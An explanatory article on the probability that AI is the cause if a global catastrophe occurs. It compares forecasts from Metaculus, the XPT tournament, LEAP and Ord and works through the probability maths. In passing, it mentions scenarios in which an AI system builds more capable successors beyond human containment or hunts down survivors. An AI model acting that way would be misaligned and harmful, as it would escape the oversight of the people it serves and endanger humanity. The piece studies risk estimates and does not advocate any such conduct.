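# The probability that AI is the cause if a global catastrophe occurs

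## The question and the two numbers it multiplies

A global catastrophe here means an event or period in which at least 10% of humanity dies within five years. With a world population a little above eight billion, that is more than 800 million deaths. The usual candidates include nuclear war, a natural pandemic, an engineered pathogen, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence. The AI scenarios vary a good deal. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes one in which an AI system helps to build far more capable versions of itself before people can understand what it has become. If its goals differ from human ones, people may then be unable to contain it.

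Public debate about AI often centers on p(doom), which Axios defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. That number combines beliefs about how dangerous the future is and how much of the danger comes from AI. Forecasters sometimes estimate these separately. They first estimate the probability that a global catastrophe from any cause happens by some date (the *base probability*), and then the probability that AI is the cause if one does happen (the *conditional share*). Multiplying the two gives the *AI risk*, the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe by that date. Unlike p(doom), the AI risk includes catastrophes that humanity could recover from, such as the loss of a tenth of its population.

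The conditional share is the number on which forecasters differ most strikingly.

### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability that one thing happens if another does. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 houses in a town burn down each year, and that bad wiring starts one in three of those fires. The chance that bad wiring will burn down a house in the town this year is 1/3 times 3/1,000, or 1/1,000. The 1/3 is the conditional probability. It concerns only the houses that burn, so a fire investigator could know it quite well without knowing how many houses the town has.

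For catastrophes the same multiplication reads:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(AI is the cause | catastrophe) × P(catastrophe)

The vertical bar means "given". This equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(A | C) = P(A and C) / P(C), because every AI catastrophe is a catastrophe, so "A and C" is the same as A. It doesn't depend on any theory about AI or require the two numbers on the right to be independent. Both numbers must use the same threshold and deadline. For example, a share estimated for catastrophes before 2100 can't be multiplied by a base probability for 2050.

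AI's share of the risk can also be calculated by dividing the probability of an AI catastrophe by the probability of any catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of any catastrophe at 10% and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 4% has committed to a share of 40%, even if they have never thought about it. Some studies collect these two probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public how likely it is that a catastrophe from any source will kill more than 10% of the world's population, and how likely it is that AI will directly cause one on that scale.

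Two catastrophes could occur before the deadline, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an AI disaster in 2060. The equation still holds if "AI is the cause" means "AI causes at least one of them", but then the shares of the different causes can add up to more than 100%.

### The Ragnarök questions

The conditional share has had its own question on Metaculus since 2018. Metaculus is a forecasting website that scores users' probabilities for future events once the outcomes are clear. Unlike in a prediction market, users don't buy or sell anything. For each question the site publishes a *community prediction*, which is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, so a few extreme ones barely move it. When 368 people had answered the question about AI's share, the histogram under Tamay Besiroglu's *Ragnarök Question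 Series* had a median of 35% and a mean of 40.2%, because some very high answers pulled the mean up. Metaculus has also computed a separate "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with good track records and pushes the result away from the middle to correct for systematic biases.

Tamay Besiroglu named the series after the destruction of the world in Norse myth. Its base question is *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Besiroglu, 2018). The answer is Yes if the human population, on Earth and possibly elsewhere, falls by at least 10% in any period of five years or less before 2100. A 10% fall in population differs slightly from a tenth of humanity dying, because births during the period offset deaths. The difference hardly matters for a sudden disaster, but it could for one that lasts five years, since the world currently has about 130 million births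 a year.

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) supplements the base question with a separate question for each cause, in the form "if a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to...?" The causes are nuclear war, AI, biotechnology, climate change or geoengineering, nanotechnology, natural pandemics and "other risks". The AI question opened on October 13, 2018, two days after the base question. It defines an AI failure catastrophe as one "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". People could disagree about whether "principally" covers, for example, a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning system, and other studies use different criteria.

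The following January, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) added a question about severity: if an AI catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the human population by 95% or more?

Metaculus asks about each cause in a separate question and doesn't constrain the medians to add up to 100%, even when only one of the outcomes can happen. In one past snapshot of the series, AI stood at 34%, nuclear war at 30%, "other" at 21%, natural pandemics at 11%, climate at 6% and nanotechnology at 3%. These add up to 105% before biotechnology is included. The possibility of two catastrophes in one century might explain a little of the excess, but more of it probably comes from different people answering different questions. The AI question has drawn 468 forecasters and the nanotechnology question 183, while the "other" question had only 30 when Metaculus showed it at 20.6%.

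Metaculus annuls a conditional question when its condition fails, and scores nobody. By that rule, if the century passes without a catastrophe, no one will learn whose estimate of AI's share was good.

### The 13.2% calculation

On February 12, 2025 Alvin Ånestrand put the two medians together in *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The Metaculus community then had the base probability at 33% and AI's share at 40%:

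0.40 × 0.33 = 0.132

Together, the two answers imply a 13.2% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe before 2100. Out of 1,000 versions of the century, 330 would have a catastrophe. AI would be the principal cause in 132 of those, and something else would be in the other 198.

Ånestrand attached "very high uncertainty" to the result, and individual forecasters' answers varied widely. The middle half of answers ranged from 14% to 52% for the base probability and from 15% to 75% for AI's share. Multiplying the two low ends gives an AI risk of 2.1%, and multiplying the two high ends gives 39%.

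Those two products can't be read as the range of the middle half of the forecasters' AI risks, because the published medians don't show which answers go together. If an optimist holds both low numbers and a pessimist holds both high ones, their average base probability is 33% and their average share is 45%, which multiply to about 15%. But their actual AI risks are 2.1% and 39%, which average about 20.5%. If they swapped shares, so that the person with the high base probability gave AI the low share, the average AI risk would drop to about 9% with the same four inputs. The first pairing seems more natural, since a person who thinks AI is very dangerous has a reason to give high answers to both questions. If so, 13.2% is probably somewhat below the average AI risk that these forecasters would state. It is best read as the AI risk of a hypothetical person who gives both median answers.

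At the time of the post, the community's median forecast on the severity question was a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would wipe out at least 95% of people, with the middle half of forecasts between 15% and 87.5%. Multiplied by the 13.2% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, this implies a 6.6% chance, or about one in fifteen, that AI causes a catastrophe this century that leads to the deaths of at least 95% of people. However, this estimate relies on three medians from three overlapping groups of forecasters.

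A single figure for AI risk up to 2100 also doesn't show how the risk is distributed over time. Spread evenly over the 75 years that remained, 13.2% comes to a little under 0.2% a year. But when a companion question asked Metaculus users when an AI catastrophe would happen, assuming that one does, their median was between 2035 and 2037. Taken at face value, that puts half of the 13.2% into roughly the first eleven years, or about 0.6% a year.

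All of these inputs have changed over time. More recent readings are 25% for the share, on Metaculus, and 35% for the base probability, on Besiroglu's question. These lower the product to just under 9%.

### Why split the estimate

Most people want to know the product, but asking for the two numbers separately is useful because very different views of the world can lead to the same AI risk. The table shows three invented forecasters.

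| Forecaster | Base probability | AI's share | AI risk | Chance of a catastrophe without an AI cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Bo | 40% | 10% | 4% | 36% |
| Cleo | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Ann and Bo would give the same answer in a survey about AI. They would have nothing to argue about there, and yet Bo expects a terrible century and Ann, for the most part, doesn't. Their dispute is about wars and pandemics, and only the split brings it out. (The last column assumes a single catastrophe at most.)

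The share is also useful alone. A foundation with a fixed budget for preventing catastrophes has to divide it among causes, and for that purpose the relative sizes of the risks matter more than their total. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay on what forecasters could contribute to AI policy, makes this case for conditional estimates: people can use them to set priorities between sources of risk without first agreeing on the absolute levels. Ann and Cleo, who are fifty times apart on the base probability, would both spend most of the money on AI. (They would also need to know how much safety a dollar buys in each field, which no probability of this kind can tell them.)

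A high share for AI does not imply a high risk of an AI catastrophe. Cleo thinks that AI would almost certainly be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, but that the chance of an AI catastrophe is below one in a thousand. That risk is nearly 150 times smaller than the 13.2% from Metaculus, although Cleo's share for AI is more than twice as large. So someone can call AI the most likely cause of a global catastrophe without predicting that one will happen. AI can also be the most likely cause with a share below one half, as in the Metaculus snapshot with seven causes, where it led the published answers with 34%.

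Some forecasters think AI is the most likely cause of a global catastrophe this century, and some of them think it is more likely than all other causes combined. Others think a nuclear war or a pandemic would cause one first. Some critics think nobody can reliably estimate the probability, a view stated in the title of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

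## What different groups of forecasters say

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that follows the forecasts of leading AI experts, superforecasters and the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). The panel has 339 experts, though not all of them answer every time (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. More than half of these "AI experts" were economists (60) or research staff at policy think tanks (97), and the rest were computer scientists (63) or people from industry (57).

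### The LEAP experts in 2026

LEAP's ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It included two catastrophe questions, one about any source and one about AI as the direct cause. Both counted only deaths among people alive at the start of the five-year period, so births can't offset deaths as they can on Metaculus.

The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) has expert medians of 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Dividing one by the other gives AI's share:

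By 2050: 2% / 4.2% = 48%

By 2100: 5% / 10% = 50%

These are *implied shares*, because nobody asked the experts for the share directly. By these estimates, AI is about as likely to cause a global catastrophe this century as all other causes combined.

The experts also made forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median AI risk by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The ratio between the two was the same for 2050 (1% and 5%) and larger for 2030 (0.08% and 1%). In the rapid scenario, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so AI's implied share is 67%.

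For these scenarios, the Forecasting Research Institute also made a more careful calculation, dividing each expert's estimate of AI risk by that expert's estimate of total risk and taking the median of the results. The median was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

Dividing the median AI risk by the median total risk can give a quite different answer from taking the median of the experts' own shares. Suppose three experts put the AI risk at 1%, 5% and 6%, and the total risk at 10%, 6% and 20%. Their own shares are 10%, 83% and 30%, so the median share is 30%. The median AI risk is 5% and the median total risk is 10%, so dividing them gives 50%. The two methods happen to agree in LEAP's rapid scenario. But the 48% and 50% above, and the implied shares in the rest of this section, come from dividing medians, which is the cruder method.

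In the rapid world, subtracting the median AI risk of 10% from the median total risk of 15% leaves 5% for everything other than AI. The forecasts without a scenario also leave 5%, from a total of 10% and an AI risk of 5%. In the slow world, an AI risk of 2% and a share of 30% would fit a total of a little under 7%, which leaves nearly 5%. Subtracting medians is imprecise, but the experts' assumptions about AI progress seem to change the AI risk a lot and the other risks very little. If so, the share an expert assigns to AI depends heavily on how capable that expert expects AI to be by 2030.

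Across all the questions in their 2025 paper, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 5% from such a panel therefore doesn't mean that most of its members believe the probability is 5%.

Superforecasters do expect AI to cause significant harm. In Wave 9, the institute asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. Forecasters who agree that AI will probably kill dozens of people can still disagree about whether anything would stop a disaster from growing to kill a tenth of humanity, which is about 16 million times as many people as 50. Some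 panelists expected early accidents to lead to protective rules long before the toll reached that level.

The institute has since asked AI models similar questions. In September 2026, their median answers for the probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 were 12.3% from AI and 19% from any cause, which imply a 65% chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred.

### The 2022 tournament

The main earlier source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which the same institute held from June to October 2022. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. There were 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens or existential risk in general. (The institute's post on the AI results has the two numbers the other way round, which can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered its AI question.)

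Participants in the XPT did much more than answer a survey. They worked in teams through four stages, wrote out the reasons for their forecasts, read each other's reasons and revised their numbers. The institute offered prizes for good written arguments. It also wanted to reward accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so it used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. This gives people a reason to think hard about the question and to understand the opposing view, though it doesn't directly reward a correct forecast of the catastrophe.

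The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar published the superforecasters' medians for several causes. The last row of this table shows the AI figure divided by the figure for any cause.

| Cause of a global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Pathogens | – | – | 1.8% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
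| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| **AI's implied share** | **1%** | **19%** | **24%** |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century, but AI's share of the total risk depended heavily on the deadline. For catastrophes by 2030, AI's share was about 1% and the nuclear share was 59%. For catastrophes by 2100, AI's share was 24% and the nuclear share was 44%. Nuclear arsenals are already a danger because they exist now, while many of the superforecasters doubted that AI capable of killing a tenth of humanity would exist by 2030.

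The figure for pathogens, unlike the others, comes from a single survey that the institute ran after the main tournament, without the rounds of team discussion. The institute had left the question out of the tournament because its funders worried that detailed public discussion of engineered pandemics could give people dangerous ideas. The superforecasters' medians in the survey were 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones, which the institute added together.

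The superforecasters' median estimates for the four causes by 2100 add up to just under 8%, about a percentage point less than the 9.05% they gave for a catastrophe from any cause. Climate change and other dangers not listed separately could explain the difference, though medians of separate questions needn't add up. The difference has little effect on AI's share, which would be 27% of the smaller total.

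The experts gave far higher numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The median AI expert put the risk from AI at 12%, which looks like 60% of the total risk.

The 60% should be read with caution because it divides one group's estimate by another's. The 12% for AI comes from thirty AI experts, while the total for the century comes from experts in all fields. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains that the matching extinction total also covers all fields in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

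AI's true share of the risk is probably below 60% for the AI experts. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so the AI experts' estimate of the total risk may well have been above 20%. If it was 25%, for example, AI's share would be 48%. The share is probably below 60% for the experts as a whole too, unless the specialists in nuclear weapons and pathogens were as worried about AI as the AI specialists were.

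Experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about AI. The AI experts' estimate of the risk from AI was 5.6 times the superforecasters', while the experts' estimate of the total risk was only 2.2 times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, in percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and a 10% chance of one from any cause. The XPT's experts had given 12% and 20% four years earlier, so AI's share of the total risk changed less than the forecasts themselves, from 60% to 50%. LEAP recruited a broader group, which alone could explain the lower forecasts. Near-term forecasts barely changed. The XPT's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 when that was eight years away, and LEAP's experts gave 0.3% with less than five years to go.

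LEAP's experts and the superforecasters of 2022 give similar probabilities of a global catastrophe this century (10% and 9.05%), but the experts attribute about twice as large a share of that risk to AI (50% and 24%). A survey about the total risk alone would not have shown this difference.

The XPT's participants also had to divide an extra $10,000 and 100 extra researchers among the risks. Both the superforecasters and the experts assigned the largest portion of each to AI, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the more likely cause. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only once, in the survey after the tournament, when they had to allocate $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar suggest that participants thought current spending on AI risk was too low. How a person would divide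 a budget is therefore a poor guide to how likely they think AI is to be the cause if a catastrophe occurs.

### Extinction

Forecasters in the XPT also estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, defined to include a fall in the population below 5,000. The superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction from AI and 1% for extinction from any cause, which implies that AI accounts for 38% of the risk. The AI experts gave 3% for AI, and the experts of all kinds gave 6% for any cause. The implied share is 50%, though the two figures again come from different groups.

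The superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, but about five times as likely to kill nearly everyone (0.38% against 0.074%). Several teams in the tournament pointed out that small isolated groups would survive most disasters, including a nuclear war. AI is one of the few possible causes from which distance might not protect them, because an AI system could have a reason to find the survivors or could make the planet uninhabitable.

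The share of extinction risk that superforecasters attributed to AI also depends on the deadline. It was 1% for extinction by 2030 and 10% for extinction by 2050 (0.03% out of a total of 0.3%).

The 38% is much less reliable than it looks. The superforecasters also gave 0.012% for pathogens and 0.0043% for non-human causes. Together with AI and nuclear weapons, these add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Dividing AI's 0.38% by 0.47% instead of 1% would raise its share to 81%.

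Some of the missing half could come from causes that the tournament didn't name, but medians can also produce such a gap by themselves. Suppose five people each see a 1% chance of extinction, each from a different source, and no risk from the other four. The median for every source is then zero, because four of the five people answer zero, but the median total is 1%. A milder version of this could have happened among the superforecasters. The published medians give AI a share of 38%, but the typical individual's share could be well above that.

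After the tournament, the institute asked some participants how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. It defined this as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The later question covered extinction from any cause, so part of each increase may be unrelated to AI. Still, the increases are consistent with LEAP's scenarios, in which forecasters' risk estimates also varied several-fold with the AI progress they expected.

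### How the Metaculus share has moved

Metaculus users directly forecast the probability that AI is the cause if a global catastrophe occurs, so it doesn't have to be calculated by dividing one forecast by another. The median was 35% early on and 30% in another snapshot. It was 40% in February 2025 and had fallen to 25% by June 2026, with 468 forecasters.

That last drop seems odd at first, because AI improved very quickly in those sixteen months. The overall probability of a catastrophe hardly changed, so the probability of one caused by AI fell by about a third, while the probability of one from some other cause rose from about 20% to about 26%.

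Metaculus users may have become more afraid of war or pandemics and less afraid of AI. The people answering may also have changed. Recent forecasts count for more, so a fairly small number of active users can move the median while hundreds of old answers lose weight. The medians alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The changes are small compared with the disagreement among users at any one time. In February 2025, the middle half of answers covered 60 percentage points.

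A table of Metaculus forecasts from September 2023 is harder to use because its total is unclear. The table gives a 6.16% risk of an AI catastrophe. Its rows for the separate causes add up to 12.7%, but the post containing it gives a total of about 17%. AI's share is 49% if the total is 12.7% and 36% if it is 17%. The lower share is closer to users' forecasts on the Metaculus question about AI's share, but that doesn't settle which total is right.

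The write-up of the XPT gives another Metaculus figure, a 3.99% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Across these snapshots, Metaculus's estimate of AI risk has varied more than threefold, from about 4% to about 13%. AI's share of the total risk seems steadier, at least on Metaculus. It has varied less than twofold, from 25% to 49%, even if the doubtful table is included.

The current 25% on Metaculus is also nearly the same as the superforecasters' 24% from 2022. But Metaculus users think a catastrophe of any kind is almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, so their estimate of the risk from AI is also about four times as high.

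### Older estimates

Before these projects, the best-known estimates came from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from "unaligned" AI, whose goals conflict with human ones, at 1 in 10, or 60% of the total risk. Engineered pandemics came next at about 1 in 30, and Ord put nuclear war at 1 in 1,000.

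Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. It excludes a disaster that kills a billion people if the rest recover. Ord's 60% is therefore comparable to the XPT's extinction figures but not to LEAP's. The superforecasters agreed with Ord that AI was the most likely of the named causes of extinction, but they thought it five times as dangerous as nuclear war, while Ord thought it a hundred times as dangerous.

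Ord's figures are one person's judgment. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, had earlier surveyed a group at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates were a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100 and a 5% chance that it would cause extinction.

The two identical answers suggest that people at the conference thought such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone if it killed a billion people. Later groups mostly disagreed. The XPT superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 18% of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the AI experts put it at 25%. Metaculus users were between the conference and the XPT, expecting about half of AI catastrophes to kill at least 95% of people. These differences are one reason why AI's share of extinction risk can't be used as its share of global catastrophe risk.

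### The shares side by side

Public statements about these risks often don't estimate AI's share of the total. For example, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) covers a Lancet study that names both dangers as threats to human survival this century and calls the likelihood of both low. That puts AI in the same class as nuclear war, but it isn't enough to calculate AI's share of the risk.

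The table lists the estimates that allow AI's share of the risk of a global catastrophe to be determined. In 2025 and 2026, Metaculus users forecast this share directly, and the AI risk is the share multiplied by their probability of a catastrophe. In the other rows, the share is the AI risk divided by the total risk.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event and deadline | AI risk | Base probability | AI's share |
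|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | More than 10% die within five years, by 2050 | 2% | 4.2% | 48% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Same, by 2100 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | Same, by 2100 | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | More than 10% die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 9.05% | 24% |
| XPT experts (AI experts for AI, all experts for the base) | 2022 | Same, by 2100 | 12% | 20% | 60% |
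| Metaculus | September 2023 | Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 6.16% | 12.7% or about 17% | 49% or 36% |
| Metaculus | February 2025 | Same, by 2100 | 13.2% | 33% | 40% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 (share) | Same, by 2100 | 8.75% | 35% | 25% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1% | 38% |
| XPT experts (AI experts for AI, all experts for the base) | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 6% | 50% |
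| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 16.7% | 60% |

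## How the share follows from AI risk and non-AI risk

A forecaster's share for AI depends on two probabilities: the AI risk and the non-AI risk, which is the probability that a global catastrophe from any other cause occurs by the same date. Write *a* for the AI risk and *b* for the non-AI risk. If at most one catastrophe can happen, the base probability is a + b, and AI's share of it is

share = a / (a + b)

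If a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5% and the chance of some other catastrophe at 10%, AI's share of the total risk is 5/15, or 33%.

Now suppose that the nuclear powers dismantle nearly all of their weapons and that new vaccines can stop almost any epidemic. The forecaster lowers the non-AI risk from 10% to 2% but still sees a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The total risk falls from 15% to 7%, while AI's share of it rises from a third to 5/7, or 71%.

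Odds make this easier to see. The odds that AI is the cause are the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't, so a share of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Dividing a/(a + b) by b/(a + b) leaves

odds = a / b

Doubling the AI risk or halving the non-AI risk doubles the odds that AI is the cause. How much the share changes depends on where it starts. If the odds double, a share of 10% becomes 18%, a share of 50% becomes 67% and a share of 90% becomes 95%.

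The fall in the Metaculus share from 40% to 25% halved the odds, from 2/3 to 1/3. The lower AI risk reduced the odds by a factor of about 1.5, and the higher non-AI risk by a factor of about 1.3.

### When both kinds of catastrophe can happen

The sum a + b counts a century with both kinds of catastrophe twice, so the base probability is really

P(any catastrophe) = a + b − P(both)

If the two kinds of catastrophe are independent, meaning that one makes the other neither more nor less likely, P(both) is simply a × b. AI's share is then

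share = a / (a + b − ab)

Suppose AI has a 12% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, other causes have a 10% chance, and the two risks are independent. Out of 1,000 versions of the century, 120 have an AI catastrophe, 100 have another kind and 12 have both, so 208 have at least one. AI causes a catastrophe in 120 of those 208, or 57.7%, and other causes do so in 100, or 48.1%. The two shares add up to 105.8% because the 12 centuries with both kinds count toward each.

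This correction hardly matters when the risks are small. The XPT's superforecasters put AI risk at 2.13% and non-AI risk at around 7%, so if the two are independent, the chance that both happen by 2100 is about 0.15%. The correction matters more on Metaculus, where subtracting AI risk from the base probability in February 2025 leaves 19.8%. Strictly, that is the chance that something else causes a catastrophe and AI doesn't. If the causes are independent, the full non-AI risk is 22.8%.

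Independence is a strong assumption, though, and the share can be very sensitive to it. Suppose the risks are still 12% and 10%, but every non-AI catastrophe also sets off an AI catastrophe, perhaps because desperate governments hand control to systems they don't understand. The 100 centuries with a non-AI catastrophe are then all among the 120 with an AI catastrophe, and AI's share is 100%. If the two never occur in the same century, AI's share is 54.5%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on both risks and still give different shares, anywhere from 54.5% to 100%.

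### Counting only the first catastrophe

Counting only the first catastrophe removes the double counting. Medical statisticians often face the same choice, because a patient can go back to hospital many times before dying. *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* (Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial in which 1,022 heart-failure patients had 3,016 rehospitalizations and 663 deaths. An analysis of first events counts at most one event per patient. This loses most of the information about heart patients, but it would lose very little about global catastrophes because few forecasters expect two in one century.

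The standard tool for first events is the *hazard*, the rate at which something happens given that nothing has happened yet. Schmeller and colleagues give each type of event its own hazard. If no event of any type has occurred yet, the probability that one of a given type occurs in a short period is that type's hazard multiplied by the length of the period. The total hazard, for an event of any type, is the sum of the separate hazards.

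Write λ (lambda) for the hazard of an AI catastrophe and μ (mu) for the hazard of all other catastrophes together. In a world that has had no catastrophe so far, consider a very short interval of length dt:

- The probability of an AI catastrophe in the interval is λ dt.
- The probability of another catastrophe is μ dt.
- The probability of both in the same interval is about λμ dt². As the interval gets shorter, this shrinks so much faster than the other two that it drops out.

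So if the first catastrophe falls in this interval, the probability that AI causes it is

λ dt / (λ dt + μ dt) = λ / (λ + μ)

The length of the interval cancels, so if both hazards stay constant, the share is the same for every interval, including the whole century.

Getting from probabilities to hazards takes one more step. With a constant hazard λ over T years, the probability that no AI catastrophe happens is e^(−λT). The AI risk is therefore a = 1 − e^(−λT), which rearranges to λT = −ln(1 − a). An AI risk of 12% gives λT = 0.1278, and a non-AI risk of 10% gives μT = 0.1054. AI's share of first catastrophes is

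0.1278 / (0.1278 + 0.1054) = 54.8%

In 12 of every 1,000 centuries, both an AI catastrophe and a non-AI catastrophe occur, and the AI catastrophe comes first in about half of those 12. The table compares the ways of counting.

| What counts, with a = 12% and b = 10% | AI's share | Other causes' share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two never happen in the same century | 54.5% | 45.5% | 100% |
| Independent causes, at least one catastrophe of the kind | 57.7% | 48.1% | 105.8% |
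| Independent causes, first catastrophe only | 54.8% | 45.2% | 100% |

The three answers for AI differ by about three percentage points, while the middle half of Metaculus answers spans 60 points. Confusion about counting rules therefore can't explain much of the disagreement between forecasters.

Extinction is simpler in that it can happen only once, but its probabilities need a more careful reading because one cause can pre-empt another. Statisticians call this *competing risks*. According to *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, a probability calculated from a single cause's hazard, such as 1 − e^(−λT), describes a hypothetical world in which nothing else can kill the patient. If the 12% and 10% above were risks of extinction in that sense, the actual chance that AI causes extinction would be 11.4%, because something else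 might cause it first. That interpretation is valid only if the causes are independent, and otherwise the result can't be interpreted as a probability.

People asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100 presumably consider the actual world, with all its other dangers. If so, a + b is exactly the total risk of extinction, and a/(a + b) needs no correction.

### Why the deadline changes the share

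If the hazards are constant, AI's share of the risk, λ/(λ + μ), is the same for every deadline. The XPT superforecasters' forecasts don't fit this, because they imply a share for AI of about 1% by 2030, 19% by 2050 and 24% by 2100.

Subtracting each of their medians from the next shows how much risk they placed in each period.

| Period | Risk from AI | Risk from other causes | AI's share of the period's risk |
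|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.01% | 0.84% | 1% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.72% | 2.28% | 24% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1.40% | 3.80% | 27% |

The non-AI risk is fairly steady at around 0.1% a year. The AI risk is about 0.001% a year until 2030 and then roughly thirty times as high, so nearly all of the change in AI's share of each year's risk happens around 2030. After that, AI accounts for about a quarter of the new risk, both before and after 2050. AI's share of the total risk is lower by 2050 than by 2100, mainly because the years before 2030 make up more of the total.

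A very crude model reproduces this. In the model, the non-AI hazard is 0.1% a year from the end of 2022, and the AI hazard is zero until the end of 2030 and 0.035% a year after that. By 2050 the accumulated risks are about 0.7% for AI and 2.8% for everything else, so AI's share is 20%. By 2100 they are about 2.45% and 7.8%, so its share is 24%. The share never rises above 0.035/0.135, or 26%, however late the deadline is.

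When hazards change over time, the probability that AI causes the first catastrophe before a deadline T is

P(AI first by T) = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) λ(t) dt

Here S(t) is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t. Schmeller and colleagues give this formula for competing risks. S(t) depends on both hazards, so a high risk of nuclear war in the 2030s would slightly reduce the chance that AI causes the first catastrophe in the 2060s. Dividing the result by the probability of any catastrophe gives the share, which is an average of λ/(λ + μ) over the time before the deadline, with more weight on moments when a first catastrophe is more likely.

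The superforecasters had a reason to expect a low AI hazard at the start. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that in 2022 their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. The XPT defined such a system by a long list of capabilities. The superforecasters' AI risk jumps well before 2060, probably because a median date of 2060 still leaves a large chance of an earlier arrival.

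The experts' forecasts follow a similar pattern, but with AI risk higher relative to nuclear risk. The XPT's published medians don't include the experts' total risk by 2030 or 2050, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives the nuclear experts' estimates of nuclear risk as 1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. The AI experts' estimates of AI risk for the same dates were 0.35%, 5% and 12%. The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is therefore 0.35, 1.47 and 1.5, compared with 0.02, 0.40 and 0.53 for the superforecasters. In both groups' forecasts, most of the increase in this ratio comes between 2030 and 2050.

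By 2026 this pattern had almost vanished. The forecasts of LEAP's experts imply an AI risk of between 0.06% and 0.09% a year in every period, and AI's implied share is almost the same by 2050 as by 2100. These experts seem to think that the dangerous period has begun or is about to begin. If AI risk has already risen, the share depends much less on the deadline.

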